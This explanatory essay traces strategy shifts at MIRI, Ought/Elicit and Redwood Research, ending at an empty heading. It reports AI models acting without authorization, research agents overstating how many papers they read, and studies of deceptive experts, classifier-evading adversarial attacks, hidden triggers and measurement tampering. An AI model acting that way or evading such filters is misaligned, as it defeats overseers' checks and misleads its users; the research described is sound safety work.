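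The prospects for a halt have improved since 2024. In September 2026, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without authorization. But OpenAI had also begun training a significantly more powerful model on August 28. Later that autumn MIRI declared that the global conversation on AI had begun. It mentioned a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, the incidents, and calls for a possible slowdown from AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees. MIRI's arguments may have prepared some of these people to speak up, but the immediate causes were events inside the companies, and there was still no international agreement to stop.

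### New staff for new work

MIRI had spent years recruiting mathematicians and engineers, but it mostly hired other people to run the campaign. MIRI (2024) told newsletter readers that the agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June to continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored the team, no longer expected significant results in time. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus, or keeping it as an independent group with restricted funding and MIRI as its fiscal sponsor. Demski wrote more bluntly that MIRI had eliminated the team. He added that the discussions beforehand had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year.

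Demski kept working on what he calls tiling agents, the question of when a self-modifying agent will preserve its safety-relevant properties. His colleagues also left to continue their research. So the people who knew this work best were not persuaded that it was hopeless. They had seen much the same evidence as MIRI's leaders and disagreed with them mostly about how long theory could be allowed to take.

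Gretta Duleba, who joined MIRI as communications manager in 2023, wrote that staffing was the main constraint on the campaign. She wanted candidates who could write extremely well, would use only valid arguments and shared MIRI's view of the danger, but few had all three qualities. She later expected to hire good writers and teach them about AI risk, which she thought was easier than teaching people who already understood the risk to write well. MIRI spent much of 2024 on hiring and training. Duleba also ruled out organizing protests or building demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, because MIRI was not especially good at either.

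By December 2025 the communications team had about seven full-time members, including Soares and Yudkowsky, the clearest examples of researchers who became campaigners. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out in September 2025 and reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. Congressman Brad Sherman held it up in the chamber the following January. MIRI (2025) reported that reviewers were often sharply divided and that several members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking, but that any effect on policy remained to be seen. One critic on the fundraising thread thought MIRI's senior people reacted badly to disagreement, and that this would hurt them more as communicators than it had as researchers.

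The technical governance team is closer to MIRI's old strengths. In its early work, the team studied questions such as whether anyone could monitor the computing power that frontier AI requires. Its members have since helped write a draft treaty, taken part in the working groups for the European Union's AI code of practice and sent comments to US agencies. One of them, Aaron Scher, spoke about verification to a United Nations scientific advisory board. As a 501(c)(3) charity, MIRI can do only limited lobbying, so much of this work is research and advice.

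In late 2026 MIRI was running a news and analysis channel called AI StopWatch, circulating a memo on China's willingness to cooperate, and publishing a policy statement that Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky had endorsed. Its stated goal is still to get humanity safely through the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, but since 2014 it has changed its strategy, its audience and the work most of its staff do.

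### Whether money forced the change

MIRI's yearly updates, along with a tax filing that a forum user called Roko summarized, give a fairly complete picture of its finances.

| Year | Spending | Money coming in or in the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $7.7 million, the highest of 2019–2023 | About $6.4 million in gifts by December |
| 2022 | $5.4 million, the lowest of 2019–2023 | About $20 million in assets at the end of the year |
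| 2024 | $5.6 million (projected) | $16 million in reserves at the end of the year |
| 2025 | $7.1 million | $10 million in reserves before the winter fundraiser |
| 2026 | $8 million (planned) | $3.4 million from that fundraiser |

A shortage of money does not explain the pivot well. MIRI held no formal fundraiser between 2019 and the end of 2025, which it attributed to major gifts in 2020 and 2021 and to its reduced research ambitions. At the end of 2022, just before the pivot, its assets would have covered more than three years of spending at that year's rate. When the agent foundations team left, MIRI was on track to end the year with just over two years' expenses in reserve, so it could have kept paying the team.

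MIRI moved into communications and policy without assured funding. Its leaders said in 2024 that they did not know how many of the funders who had supported alignment research would also support the new work. They thought the new message might attract more money because it was simpler and less technical, but they also warned that they might have to scale back drastically. The book cost far more to produce and promote than it earned.

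Grimes and colleagues proposed that plentiful money can also make an organization less committed to its original work. MIRI partly fits that description. Its improved finances helped it start the second research program in 2017, and the gifts of 2020 and 2021 let its leaders spend two years looking for a new direction without showing donors a plan. But the donors had been supporting research, and their money gave MIRI no reason to choose a public campaign over another attempt at the mathematics. The reasons MIRI gave for that choice, slow research and a more receptive public, fit the dates better.

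In December 2025, after the pivot, MIRI sought $6 million and raised $1.8 million from small donors, plus $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Together with its reserves, this gave it about $13.4 million, enough for roughly 20 months of planned spending and short of its two-year target.

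## Ought: from experiments on divided reasoning to a research assistant sold to scientists

MIRI kept its second research program private, so outsiders could not work out why it failed. Ought, a smaller nonprofit, published the data from its main experiment, which show that the experiment settled little. Its staff then built Elicit, a product that drug companies now pay for.

### Solving a problem that nobody sees whole

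Ought wanted to know whether many people can solve a hard problem together if each of them sees only a small piece. Some tasks can clearly be divided this way. For example, a thousand clerks can add up a million numbers if each adds a thousand and passes on the total. It is much less obvious that people can judge an argument or answer a scientific question this way, because the meaning of one part often depends on the rest.

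A positive answer would help people supervise AI systems whose work is too long or difficult for any one person to check. Suppose a system writes a 3,000-page argument that a new drug is safe. If the argument can be divided into steps that each take a few minutes to judge, a group of ordinary reviewers could check all of it, and so could weaker AI models that people already trust.

Some researchers also hoped to train AI this way, in a scheme called iterated distillation and amplification. A person answers a hard question by handing easier subquestions to copies of a model. Developers then train a new model to give the same answer directly, and the person uses copies of the new model to answer harder questions. *AI safety needs great product builders*, a recruiting appeal from Ought, called factored cognition a likely "linchpin" of the scheme. If hard questions do not divide well, each round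 trains the next model on poor answers.

Ought first tested the idea on people, without AI. Stuhlmüller, Ought's chief executive, said that the first experiments were small, that the participants knew the research background, and that longer experiments with paid contractors would follow. In one format, participants solved mathematical programming puzzles in relay, each working for a few minutes before passing their notes to the next person. The alignment researcher John Wentworth later heard from a participant that people spent their time catching up and repeating each other's work, until somebody ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle alone. Wentworth thought this secondhand account basically matched Ought's own write-up.

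### From doing the work to checking it

During 2019 Ought switched from splitting up tasks to splitting up the evaluation of work that experts had done. Evaluation is closer to how developers train AI, since they often reward a model for answers that human judges approve.

In the new format, a judge had to answer a question about a text, such as what a critic thought of a music album, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole text proposed different answers. One was honest, and the other tried to get the judge to accept a plausible wrong answer, as a deceptive AI might. The judge could ask up to six questions before deciding. The experts gave competing answers to each question, and a new judge with the same reading limit chose between them. This continued until a judge could decide without asking more questions. By October, over 60 participants were putting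 in a total of more than 150 hours a week.

Ought also tried to automate the splitting with GPT-2, an early language model. Its system broke complex questions into simpler ones, looked each up on Google and combined the results. It correctly answered about 30 percent of the questions in a standard test set.

### The film-review experiment

Ought published its most detailed results in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90 percent sure that the claim was true, or at least 90 percent sure that it was false. Either way, the expert argued for the claim with subclaims and supported each subclaim with short quotes. A second expert added quotes that undermined each step.

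Ought called the result a claim tree and tested each tree at three depths. At depth 0, judges saw only the main claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotes for and against it. At depth 2, the argument had subclaims, and each judge saw a single step. Some judges estimated how likely a subclaim was, given its quotes. Others estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. A review could be about 5,000 characters long, but a judge assessing quotes saw at most 200 characters on each side.

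At least four people judged each step, and Ought combined their estimates by taking a percentile. If four judges gave 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent, the 25th percentile would be 17.5 percent. The step passed if the percentile was above a chosen threshold. Ought then applied a weakest-link rule, accepting the main claim only if every step passed. This rule makes sense for catching deception because a false argument may be sound at every step but one.

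The analysis covered 49 trees, 24 with true main claims and 25 with false ones, and 2,722 judgments across the three depths. With the best settings Ought could find, the depth-2 results were:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 10 | 14 |
| False claims | 1 | 24 |

Ought summarized results like these with three measures:

- Precision, the share of accepted claims that were true: 10 / (10 + 1) ≈ 0.91
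- Recall, the share of true claims that were accepted: 10 / (10 + 14) ≈ 0.42
- Accuracy, the share of all claims classified correctly: (10 + 24) / 49 ≈ 0.69

Ought cared most about precision because accepting a false claim is more dangerous for an overseer than rejecting a true one. The accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because rejecting every claim would have been right on 25 of the 49, an accuracy of 0.51.

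Still, the judges learned something from the fragments. People who saw only the main claim did no better than chance, guessing right on 20 of 51. When Ought scored each step at the 25th percentile, nine false claims and one true claim had a step that scored below 25 percent.

### Why the experiment settled so little

Ought chose the percentile and the threshold after seeing the data, and other choices gave much worse results at depth 2:

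| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The 1st percentile is close to the lowest estimate anyone gave, so the most skeptical judge practically decided each step in the first two rows. At a precision of 0.60, four of every ten accepted claims were false.

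The results were so sensitive because judges disagreed widely about the same step, and such disagreement affects longer arguments more. Suppose judges pass each sound step 90 percent of the time, independently of the other steps. A sound four-step argument, about the average length here, would survive 0.9⁴ ≈ 66 percent of the time, but a sound 20-step argument only 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12 percent. Ought hoped eventually to check claims about entire collections of books, which would require far more reliable judges or a more forgiving rule.

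The experiment also did not show that dividing an argument further helps. Depth 1 reached a precision of 0.82 and an accuracy of 0.65 with its own best settings, and Ought could not tell whether the small difference from depth 2 was real. Some depth-2 judges had also seen slightly more text.

Ought examined the mistakes under the 25th-percentile setting and listed nine false claims that the judges had accepted (the precision figure implies eight). In eight of the nine cases, judges had not noticed that important evidence was missing. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the characters "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer meant immature adults. Details scattered across the review, such as one character's college degree, made this clear, but the second expert could not fit them into a short quote.

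A supporter of factored cognition can blame the rules of the experiment, because an expert allowed to state the objection in plain words might have corrected the judges. A critic can reply that losing context is what goes wrong when people divide up reasoning, and the data fit both views. Ought's employees also wrote the claims and picked ones that suited small trees, so the results provide little evidence about harder material.

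The January report proposed larger trees and better instructions, but it did not say what result would make Ought give up. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, announced the findings on an online forum in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020). In the post's only comment, Wei Dai, a longtime participant in alignment discussions, later asked whether this had been the final update, since the results did not seem conclusive and he could find none of the further experiments Ought had talked about. When Ought announced its next project, it mentioned that it had wrapped up these experiments at the end of 2019, before the January report came out.

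### From forecasting to scientific papers

That project was the first version of Elicit, a tool for people who forecast events by judgment. It let them record probabilities, track how their beliefs changed and work together. Ought planned to automate more of their reasoning over time. It also wrote a forecasting library for programmers. Ought found that a lack of careful research often held back good forecasts more than a lack of forecasting software did, so it shifted its focus to research.

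In 2021 Ought rebuilt Elicit around reviews of scientific literature. The software treated searching, summarizing and classifying papers as separate tasks for language models and linked the tasks. Its monthly users grew from about 1,500 to around 10,000 by August 2022, when Ought had ten staff and described its work as a "product-driven approach to AI alignment".

One of Ought's founders called Elicit the natural continuation of the earlier experiments, with language models doing the small pieces of work that people had done before. Elicit did keep the idea of dividing up reasoning, but Ought was no longer running controlled tests of whether it works. The 2019 experiments had included an expert who tried to mislead the judge. An ordinary literature search has nobody in that role, so a user's satisfaction is weak evidence that the method would expose a deceptive model.

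Ought made this first change partly because its experiments had been hard to interpret, language models had improved, and the team, by its own account, liked building things. Pressure to earn money is a poor explanation, because in August 2022 Ought was still only experimenting with asking Elicit's users for donations.

### The argument for doing alignment research through a product

Ought argued that outcome-based training, in which developers reward a model when its final answer looks right, may teach the model to produce answers that merely look right. Ought wanted to supervise the process instead, by building a system out of steps that people understand and can check. For example, to find out whether a medical trial was double-blind, Elicit could check whether each paragraph mentions a placebo, and a user could then read the paragraph behind the answer. Ought thought this mattered most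 for questions such as long-range forecasts, where nobody can wait for the outcome. It also expected the industry to find outcome-based systems hard to abandon once it depended on them, so it wanted a successful alternative in use early.

During the film-review period, choosing a task had been about as hard as designing the method, and when an experiment failed, the researchers could not tell whether the task or the method was at fault. A product also seemed likely to solve this problem, because Elicit's users brought their own tasks and could mark wrong answers. If the tool worked well, other developers might copy its design out of self-interest, even if they cared little about safety.

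Ought admitted that the two goals could conflict. An impressive research result might be useless to customers, and Ought might learn nothing about alignment from building the feature they wanted most. Sometimes using a bigger model could be the best way to improve the product. Ought was a nonprofit at the time, and said it would probably find good choices harder to make as a for-profit company.

Readers of Ought's posts raised other doubts. One pointed out that the small models inside the system might themselves be misaligned, and that a system of many harmless parts could still pursue a harmful aim very effectively. Ought replied that a small model with little memory has less room for hidden knowledge, but conceded that some outcome-based training was unavoidable. Another reader suggested putting less effort into a commercially successful product and more into designing safe systems. Ought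 answered that, as a nonprofit, it had no obligation to succeed commercially and would pursue commercial success only as far as it helped people reason well.

### Wentworth's case against dividing up problems

In 2022 Wentworth attacked the idea behind both the experiments and the product. In a post he labeled an intentionally one-sided rant, he argued that companies have had strong reasons to divide up intellectual work for centuries and are still bad at it. He gave the example of a business owner and a lawyer writing a contract together. The lawyer does not fully know what the owner wants, the owner does not know the law, and an owner who was also a legal expert would usually write a better contract than the pair. An engineer in the discussion recalled that the best fix for a problem with a laser was sometimes a different algorithm, and that finding such a fix takes someone who understands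 both.

Wentworth accepted that production lines and competitive markets divide some work very well. But he objected to relying on division for alignment, where nearly every subproblem would have to split cleanly and a single one that did not could spoil the result. He also worried that in very large groups, if people pass on whatever convinces them, the most persuasive answers may reach the top instead of the most accurate, even when everyone is honest.

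Wei Dai, who was also skeptical of these schemes, doubted that human organizations are a good guide. Economists mostly blame the inefficiency of organizations on members' conflicting interests, a problem that copies of one AI model would not have. Wentworth replied that he had worked at startups where about 20 people basically shared a goal and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Another participant added that even colleagues who trust each other find it hard to know how burdensome a request will be for the other person. A more hopeful researcher noted that developers could work out an elaborate system of cooperation once and give it to every copy of a model, while a company has to teach each employee separately. Wentworth accepted this point, said that testing it on people should be a high priority, and credited Ought with having done roughly that.

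The film-review results fit Wentworth's view that divided work loses context. But Ought's judges had little chance to develop a shared method, so they are poor stand-ins for copies of a well-trained model. Elicit's success doesn't refute his view, because much of a literature review consists of asking the same questions about many separate papers, and he agreed that this kind of work can be divided.

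Paul Christiano had proposed one of the main schemes that depended on dividing up problems. Wentworth also recalled asking him in 2019 what he would do if Ought's experiments failed. Christiano said he would go back to more foundational research, and by 2022 he had done so at ARC, which he founded.

### The 2023 spin-out

In September 2023 Ought sold its intellectual property to Elicit, the new public benefit corporation, and most of its staff moved there. The danger in such a sale is that insiders buy a charity's property for too little. Ought left the decision to Evans, Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt, three board members without conflicts of interest. They took advice from nonprofit lawyers and obtained an independent valuation. Their announcement gave neither the price nor the size of Ought's new stake in Elicit, so outsiders could not judge from it how good the deal was for Ought.

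The board's main reason for the sale was that Elicit could now raise money and grow. Elicit announced $9 million in seed funding led by the investment firm Fifty Years, with smaller investors including Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Money therefore explains this second change much better than the first. But Elicit's audience had grown quickly since 2022, and the board presented the sale as a way to expand the product rather than rescue it. The board also thought the stake made the deal financially prudent for Ought.

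A year earlier, Ought had considered its nonprofit status a safeguard against putting the product ahead of the research, but Elicit now has investors who expect a return.

### Elicit's research since the spin-out

In October 2023 Elicit said it would contribute to AI safety by improving the reasoning behind important decisions and showing that process supervision works in practice. It hoped users would learn to demand transparent systems and that the large AI developers would then support them.

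In February 2025 Elicit raised another $22 million, at a valuation of $100 million, to expand beyond academic research. By then it had more than 400,000 monthly users. In October 2026 Elicit claimed on its home page that over 5 million researchers trusted it, although this appears to be a running total, not a monthly count. The company now works with seven of the 20 largest life sciences companies. Their scientists use Elicit for tasks such as comparing possible drug targets and defending a drug's price with evidence.

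In *Radically Better Reasoning*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Stuhlmüller argued that the case for process supervision still holds. He described asking several AI research agents to analyze about 100 papers on the toxicity of a cancer drug, then asking how many they had read. General-purpose chatbots replied that they had not done all the work. This was one informal trial, and he was comparing his own product with its competitors, but it shows the kind of failure that checking only the final report would miss.

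Elicit's solution is a small programming language. An AI agent writes a plan in it, such as screening every paper and then extracting data from each, and the software carries out the plan exactly as written. A customer can therefore be sure that the 9,999th document got the same treatment as the fifth. But large developers supply the models that write these plans and carry out the steps, and they train those models mainly on outcomes. Stuhlmüller described Elicit's approach as a patch one level above that problem. He said it is still an open question how much of the solution should come from better checks on the process and how much from better checks on the output.

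Elicit publishes little that resembles Ought's early research. As of 2026, the latest mission post on its blog with alignment or AI risk in the title was from February 2024. It argued that safer designs can also bring immediate commercial value. An engineering post from January 2025 argued that reinforcement learning, or training by reward, cannot deliver safe intelligence in the long run. *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, which Elicit published in November 2025, asked whether AI tools can improve human reasoning in time to matter. These posts concern what developers should build, whereas Elicit's experiments mostly measure its product. In *Comparing Elicit to Web Search APIs*, Prasad (2026) reported that Elicit's search found 60.3 percent of the relevant papers in a biomedical test within 50 results, compared with 40.3 percent for the next-best system.

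Elicit has kept the language of the founding agenda. Its job advertisement *Senior Software Engineer* lists a better understanding of safe designs for artificial general intelligence among the company's aims, in the same words that Ought used in 2022. *Shape the future of research*, a recruiting page, makes a commercial case for alignment, arguing that the company needs it to succeed because customers pay for truthful answers in high-stakes work. This gives Elicit a good reason to make its own answers reliable, but less reason to study how people could supervise an AI much more capable than they are, which no customer needs for a literature review.

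Ought still exists, but in 2023 its board expected it to do very little for several years. It may resume work if Elicit returns profits to its investors.

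## Redwood Research: two research programs dropped after disappointing results

Paul Christiano, whose plans depended on the kind of divided reasoning that Ought tested, suggested the first project at Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Redwood began its applied research in mid-2021 with about six technical staff. By spring 2023 it had largely given up two research programs, the first to build a filter that would never let a bad output through and the second to explain how models compute their answers.

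Redwood has been unusually frank about both failures. In a podcast Redwood published in January 2026, co-founder Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, who joined around the end of 2021, discussed them in detail and mostly blamed themselves. They were speaking three years later, so what Redwood wrote at the time is a useful check on their memories.

### A filter that was never supposed to fail

In September 2021 Redwood Research described a plan to make a story-writing model that never continued a story with someone getting injured. The injuries stood in for catastrophes caused by AI. A future AI system might take millions of actions, any one of which could be disastrous. People could judge any single action by looking closely, but there would be too many to check this way. An automatic filter could check them all, but it would have to catch every dangerous action without blocking so many harmless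 ones that nobody wanted to use the system.

The first goal was a filter so reliable that nobody could find a story opening that had a noticeable chance of producing an injury. Shlegeris was unsure how literally to take "never", and suggested aiming for a level of reliability that the team could reach only by inventing something new. The staff planned to search for failures until they could find no more, then offer outsiders a bounty for finding one. The plan had a fairly clear target, but it didn't specify a date or result that would make Redwood give up.

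One model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. A smaller model, the classifier, then estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and generated another. Damage to skeletons and robots did not count as injury, so the people labeling the examples had to ask how to treat vampires and the Terminator.

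Redwood tried to strengthen the classifier with adversarial training, in which people search for inputs that make a model fail and then train it on those inputs. It did this in three rounds:

1. Contractors wrote injurious passages by hand that the classifier wrongly accepted.
2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased such passages to produce more of them.
3. Contractors rewrote existing passages with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

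The three rounds added about 19,000 labeled training examples. The results are in a conference paper by Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*:

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injurious passages missed, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless passages rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Average time for a contractor to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
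| Average time with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The classifier was already very reliable on ordinary stories before adversarial training, mostly because Redwood had set a strict threshold, rejecting any sentence with an estimated injury probability above roughly 0.2 percent. That blocked about a quarter of harmless passages, yet human raters found the surviving sentences about as good as unfiltered ones. Adversarial training brought no measurable improvement on ordinary stories. One intermediate version missed 3 passages instead of 2, but even a test set of 100,000 passages was too small to show whether that difference was real.

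Adversarial training made deliberate attacks take about twice as long. The original aim was a classifier that nobody could beat, but a contractor with no special tools could still beat the final version in under an hour.

### The first announcement and its correction

Redwood Research announced the results in May 2022 as progress toward techniques that might substantially reduce the risk of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well only while developers are training it. The announcement estimated that finding a failure by labeling random passages would cost about $10,000, while a contractor with the attack tool could find one for about $8. A reader objected that contractors without the tool would also do far better than random sampling. When Redwood compared contractors with and without the tool, it cut the time to find a failure in the original classifier from 20 minutes to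 13.

Another reader, Oliver Habryka, asked whether the project had worked. He had hoped for an approach that would make the classifier many orders of magnitude harder to fool, but he saw a doubling. Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, replied that he had also hoped for more. That August, in the interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, he told Daniel Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing" and that the team had originally thought it might reach many more nines of reliability.

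In September, Redwood Research published a full correction, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. The team wrote that it had fallen "well short" of its target and regretted giving a misleading impression of its success. It also described a new failure, in which a staff member spent about 40 minutes with the attack tool and produced a sentence where a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier assigned a 0.10 percent probability of an injury, low enough to let the sentence through.

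The team blamed several of its own choices. It had told contractors to get the classifier's score as low as possible, so they wrote borderline cases, and the classifier never trained on blatant ones. The team also retrained the classifier only once during the last round, which let contractors reuse the same tricks. The classifier may then have learned to recognize those tricks without getting better at recognizing injuries in general.

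The task was also a poor match for the danger of a capable system causing harm on purpose. A small model could fail simply because it did not understand the story, and a bigger model would avoid many of these failures, so they would teach researchers little about preventing deliberate harm. The team concluded that it had neither succeeded nor shown that adversarial training cannot work. Like Ought's film-review experiment, the project took a lot of work and left its main question unanswered.

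Shlegeris has since attributed the first announcement's very positive tone to competition with Anthropic, which had recently started and was trying to recruit the same people. Redwood wanted to become the standard place for safety researchers to work. He believed Anthropic was overselling itself and felt he had to keep up, which he now considers a mistake. His view of Anthropic is a competitor's, but he is also admitting that the need for staff affected how Redwood reported its research.

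The team continued the program after the correction. In September 2022 it still called adversarial training one of the most promising ways to prevent rare disasters, and it moved to simpler tasks that a computer could check. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who advised on the work, recalled that the team stopped after several months because it had made less progress than it wanted.

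### Could a literature review have predicted the failure?

In spring 2023 a group of outside critics published a long assessment of Redwood. They called the failure of the injury classifier "wholly unsurprising", because hundreds or even thousands of researchers had spent almost a decade trying to make models resistant to attack, with little success. On one standard test, the best defense still failed more than half the time against barely visible changes to photographs. Redwood's problem was harder because its attackers could write anything they liked. The critics thought a more thorough literature review and some conversations with specialists could have saved considerable time and money.

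Steinhardt replied that people can tell a similar story about any ambitious project once it has failed. Colleagues had advised him against many of his own most successful projects, expecting them to fail. He thought Redwood had picked an interesting problem and executed it badly, mainly by taking too long to notice that its methods were not working. He also thought Redwood had made a mistake by combining two ambitious goals, defending against unrestricted attacks and using a definition of failure that only humans could apply.

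The critics then clarified that their complaint was that Redwood had brought no new idea to the problem, and that they had no objection to the problem itself. Steinhardt still disagreed, but he said the later work on simpler tasks should have reached a stopping point within one or two months. He attributed part of the delay to the team not knowing the literature. For example, the team was stuck for a few weeks on something equivalent to a known issue.

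Steinhardt was not neutral, since he had advised Redwood, but his general point is sound. A rule against working on problems that many others have failed to solve would exclude most of the directions that alignment organizations are founded to pursue. The critics have a stronger case about how long the work took. Redwood could not have learned from a review of earlier work whether a new approach could succeed, but a review would probably have shortened the unsuccessful attempts. Shlegeris similarly now wishes Redwood had assumed that its first machine learning paper would go badly and had chosen a project lasting about a month.

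### Testing explanations of what a model computes

In late 2021, Redwood's leaders decided that the classifier project had gone pretty well, a conclusion Shlegeris now considers premature, and split the staff between adversarial training and a new interpretability program. Anthropic had shared some unpublished interpretability work with Redwood, and Christiano thought the direction was reasonable. If researchers could read a model's internal computations well enough, they could check whether it was plotting against them before anyone used it.

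Shlegeris also thought interpretability would suit his talent for inventing mathematical concepts. He now regrets giving this so much weight, because the research turned out to need other skills more. His own tastes therefore had a good deal to do with Redwood's entry into the field.

Researchers in the field had mostly judged their explanations by methods they made up for each case. The team's main contribution was a general test, which it introduced in late 2022 in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*. The test has three steps:

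1. The researchers state precisely which parts of the model's computation matter for a task, what information each of those parts uses, and, by implication, what does not matter.
2. A program runs the model and swaps in values from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap will make no difference.
3. The researchers measure how much of the model's performance survives.

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a model guesses whether restaurant reviews are positive, and a researcher claims that it only checks for the word "good". Under that claim, the model should treat "The soup was good" and "Nothing here is good" the same way, so the program may swap internal values between them. If the model also uses the word "nothing", some of its guesses will change. Suppose the model is right 90 percent of the time normally, 70 percent of the time after all the permitted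 swaps, and 50 percent of the time when it guesses at random. The explanation then accounts for half of what the model achieves beyond chance:

(70 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 0.50

Redwood tried the test on explanations of three behaviors. The first was a small model's ability to tell whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The second was a small language model's ability to continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting "Lovelace" after "Ada" if the full name appeared earlier in the text. The third was the way GPT-2 completes a sentence such as "Ann and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to" with "Ann". Redwood's researchers had already published an explanation of the third.

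| Explanation tested | Performance that survived |
|---|---|
| Parentheses, broad claims only | 93% |
| Parentheses, all detailed claims | 72% |
| Repeated sequences, simple explanation | 35% |
| Repeated sequences, after several additions | 86% |
| Choice of name, looser version | 50% |
| Choice of name, stricter version | 22% |

Alexandre Variengien, who helped develop the published explanation, ran the tests in the last two rows. His earlier paper had used a more lenient check, and the same explanation scored 87 percent on it. The new results varied widely from sentence to sentence. He concluded that the explanation was less complete than he had thought, but the scores were not low enough to seriously undermine the paper's claims.

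These numbers are hard to judge. A few months after the method came out, Shlegeris admitted he had been wrong to think he knew how to interpret them. A score of 50 percent could mean an explanation is basically wrong, or that it is mostly right but leaves out many minor factors. He did think scores near 95 percent would have justified more confidence. When Redwood first published the method, it presented the rise from 35 to 86 percent as a success because the test had helped researchers improve a poor explanation. It also expected to rely heavily on causal scrubbing in future interpretability work.

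### The "is" and "was" study

Greenblatt reached a more pessimistic view in a different way. He wanted to know how small language models, with two to four layers, decide whether the next word is more likely to be "is" or "was". He chose this behavior because it contributes relatively heavily to the models' overall performance, whereas most interpretability researchers choose behaviors that look easy to explain.

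He rewrote the models' calculations as a sum of terms, some capturing the effect of individual words and others the effect of words in combination. He then read a lot of web text to see what each term responded to. He found a large collection of small rules, with corrections to those rules and further corrections on top. One of them, for instance, gave a word slightly more weight if it had a capital letter. He found no simple way to write it all down, and no obvious way to reproduce the models' predictions except by training another model.

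Greenblatt concluded that researchers often find one real mechanism and mistake it for the whole explanation. But Redwood never published most of this work, so outsiders cannot check it. Greenblatt also says he made many poor decisions and spent too much effort on computing infrastructure. His results come from very small models, and he acknowledges that they may not fully apply to larger ones.

### The rethink of December 2022

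Around the end of 2022, Redwood ran REMIX, a training program in which 30 to 50 mostly junior researchers applied its interpretability methods. During a week-long break in December, Shlegeris asked himself whether this research deserved so much of Redwood's effort, and he became much more doubtful. Greenblatt remembers that both of them were already pessimistic before REMIX began.

Redwood's researchers also considered which safety problems could be solved only by understanding a model's internal computations. For almost every specific problem, they could think of an easier method that did not require a detailed human explanation. This argument does not depend on the causal scrubbing scores, because even a fairly complete explanation would be a poor use of staff time if a simpler technique did the same job.

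In the first half of 2023, Redwood tested this by looking for problems on which methods that use a model's internals would beat methods that only observe its behavior. In one project, researchers tried to detect hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and in another, cases where a model had tampered with the measurements people use to check its work. They began the first project with complicated methods, including ideas from causal scrubbing, but simple methods did better. Simple methods also worked best in the second project.

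Since then Redwood has concentrated on limiting the harm an AI model could do if its developers fail to align it. In a later review, Shlegeris wrote that causal scrubbing was an important reason Redwood left interpretability, and that he wished Redwood had never entered the field.

### How much money and staffing contributed

The critics counted just over $21 million in grants to Redwood by spring 2023, including $20 million from Open Philanthropy. About $14 million of this was for Redwood's own work, and the rest paid for Constellation, a large office it ran for several organizations. The FTX Future Fund had also awarded Redwood $6.6 million, but Redwood never received it because the cryptocurrency company behind the fund collapsed in November 2022.

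The rethink came one month after that collapse, but financial pressure seems an unlikely cause. Open Philanthropy had given Redwood a second grant of $10 million that year, and one of the funder's chief executives sat on Redwood's board. Few alignment nonprofits had more secure funding. Critics mainly worried that close ties to its funder had brought a young organization too much money with too little scrutiny.

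The new direction was also not an obvious way to raise income. Shlegeris traces it to a 2023 meeting where Ajeya Cotra, an Open Philanthropy employee, asked what he and Greenblatt would do if they had to align AI systems immediately. Shlegeris had already been giving talks on the same question for years, although a question from a funder's employee can carry extra weight.

Redwood shrank during the changes, from a peak of 15 researchers, counting people on work trials, to 10 by spring 2023. About ten people, including two contributors to the causal scrubbing report, had left in several rounds of layoffs and other departures. The critics said that each change of direction had led Redwood to dismiss several people. They also reported burnout and some abrupt dismissals, based on conversations with current and former staff. Redwood disputed their claim that its leaders did not prioritize work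 culture.

A shortage of experienced staff may have affected the research more than it affected the decision to stop. In early 2023 Redwood's most experienced machine learning researcher had spent four years at OpenAI, and the critics thought that more senior researchers would have prevented some of the disruption. Greenblatt has attributed many of the mistakes in the interpretability work to the team "generically not being very good researchers". If he is right, the disappointing results partly reflected the team's ability, and a stronger group might have got further with the same agenda.

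Some outside evidence suggests that the problem was also hard. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a debate that Greenblatt and Shlegeris had with Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, opened with the complaint that current work fails to explain much of models' performance. By July 2025, Nanda too had given up hope of completely reverse-engineering models, he told the interviewer Rob Wiblin, although he still considered interpretability useful. Researchers at Anthropic have generally remained more hopeful.

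Redwood would probably have left interpretability even if it had kept the FTX money, because its leaders had stopped believing that detailed explanations were the easiest way to solve any particular safety problem. If it had lost the money but had much better results, it would more likely have shrunk the program than dropped it. Of the explanations considered so far, disappointing research fits both changes best. In the first program, however, the disappointment came from a project that the team thought it had run badly.

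### Whether Redwood is now too cautious

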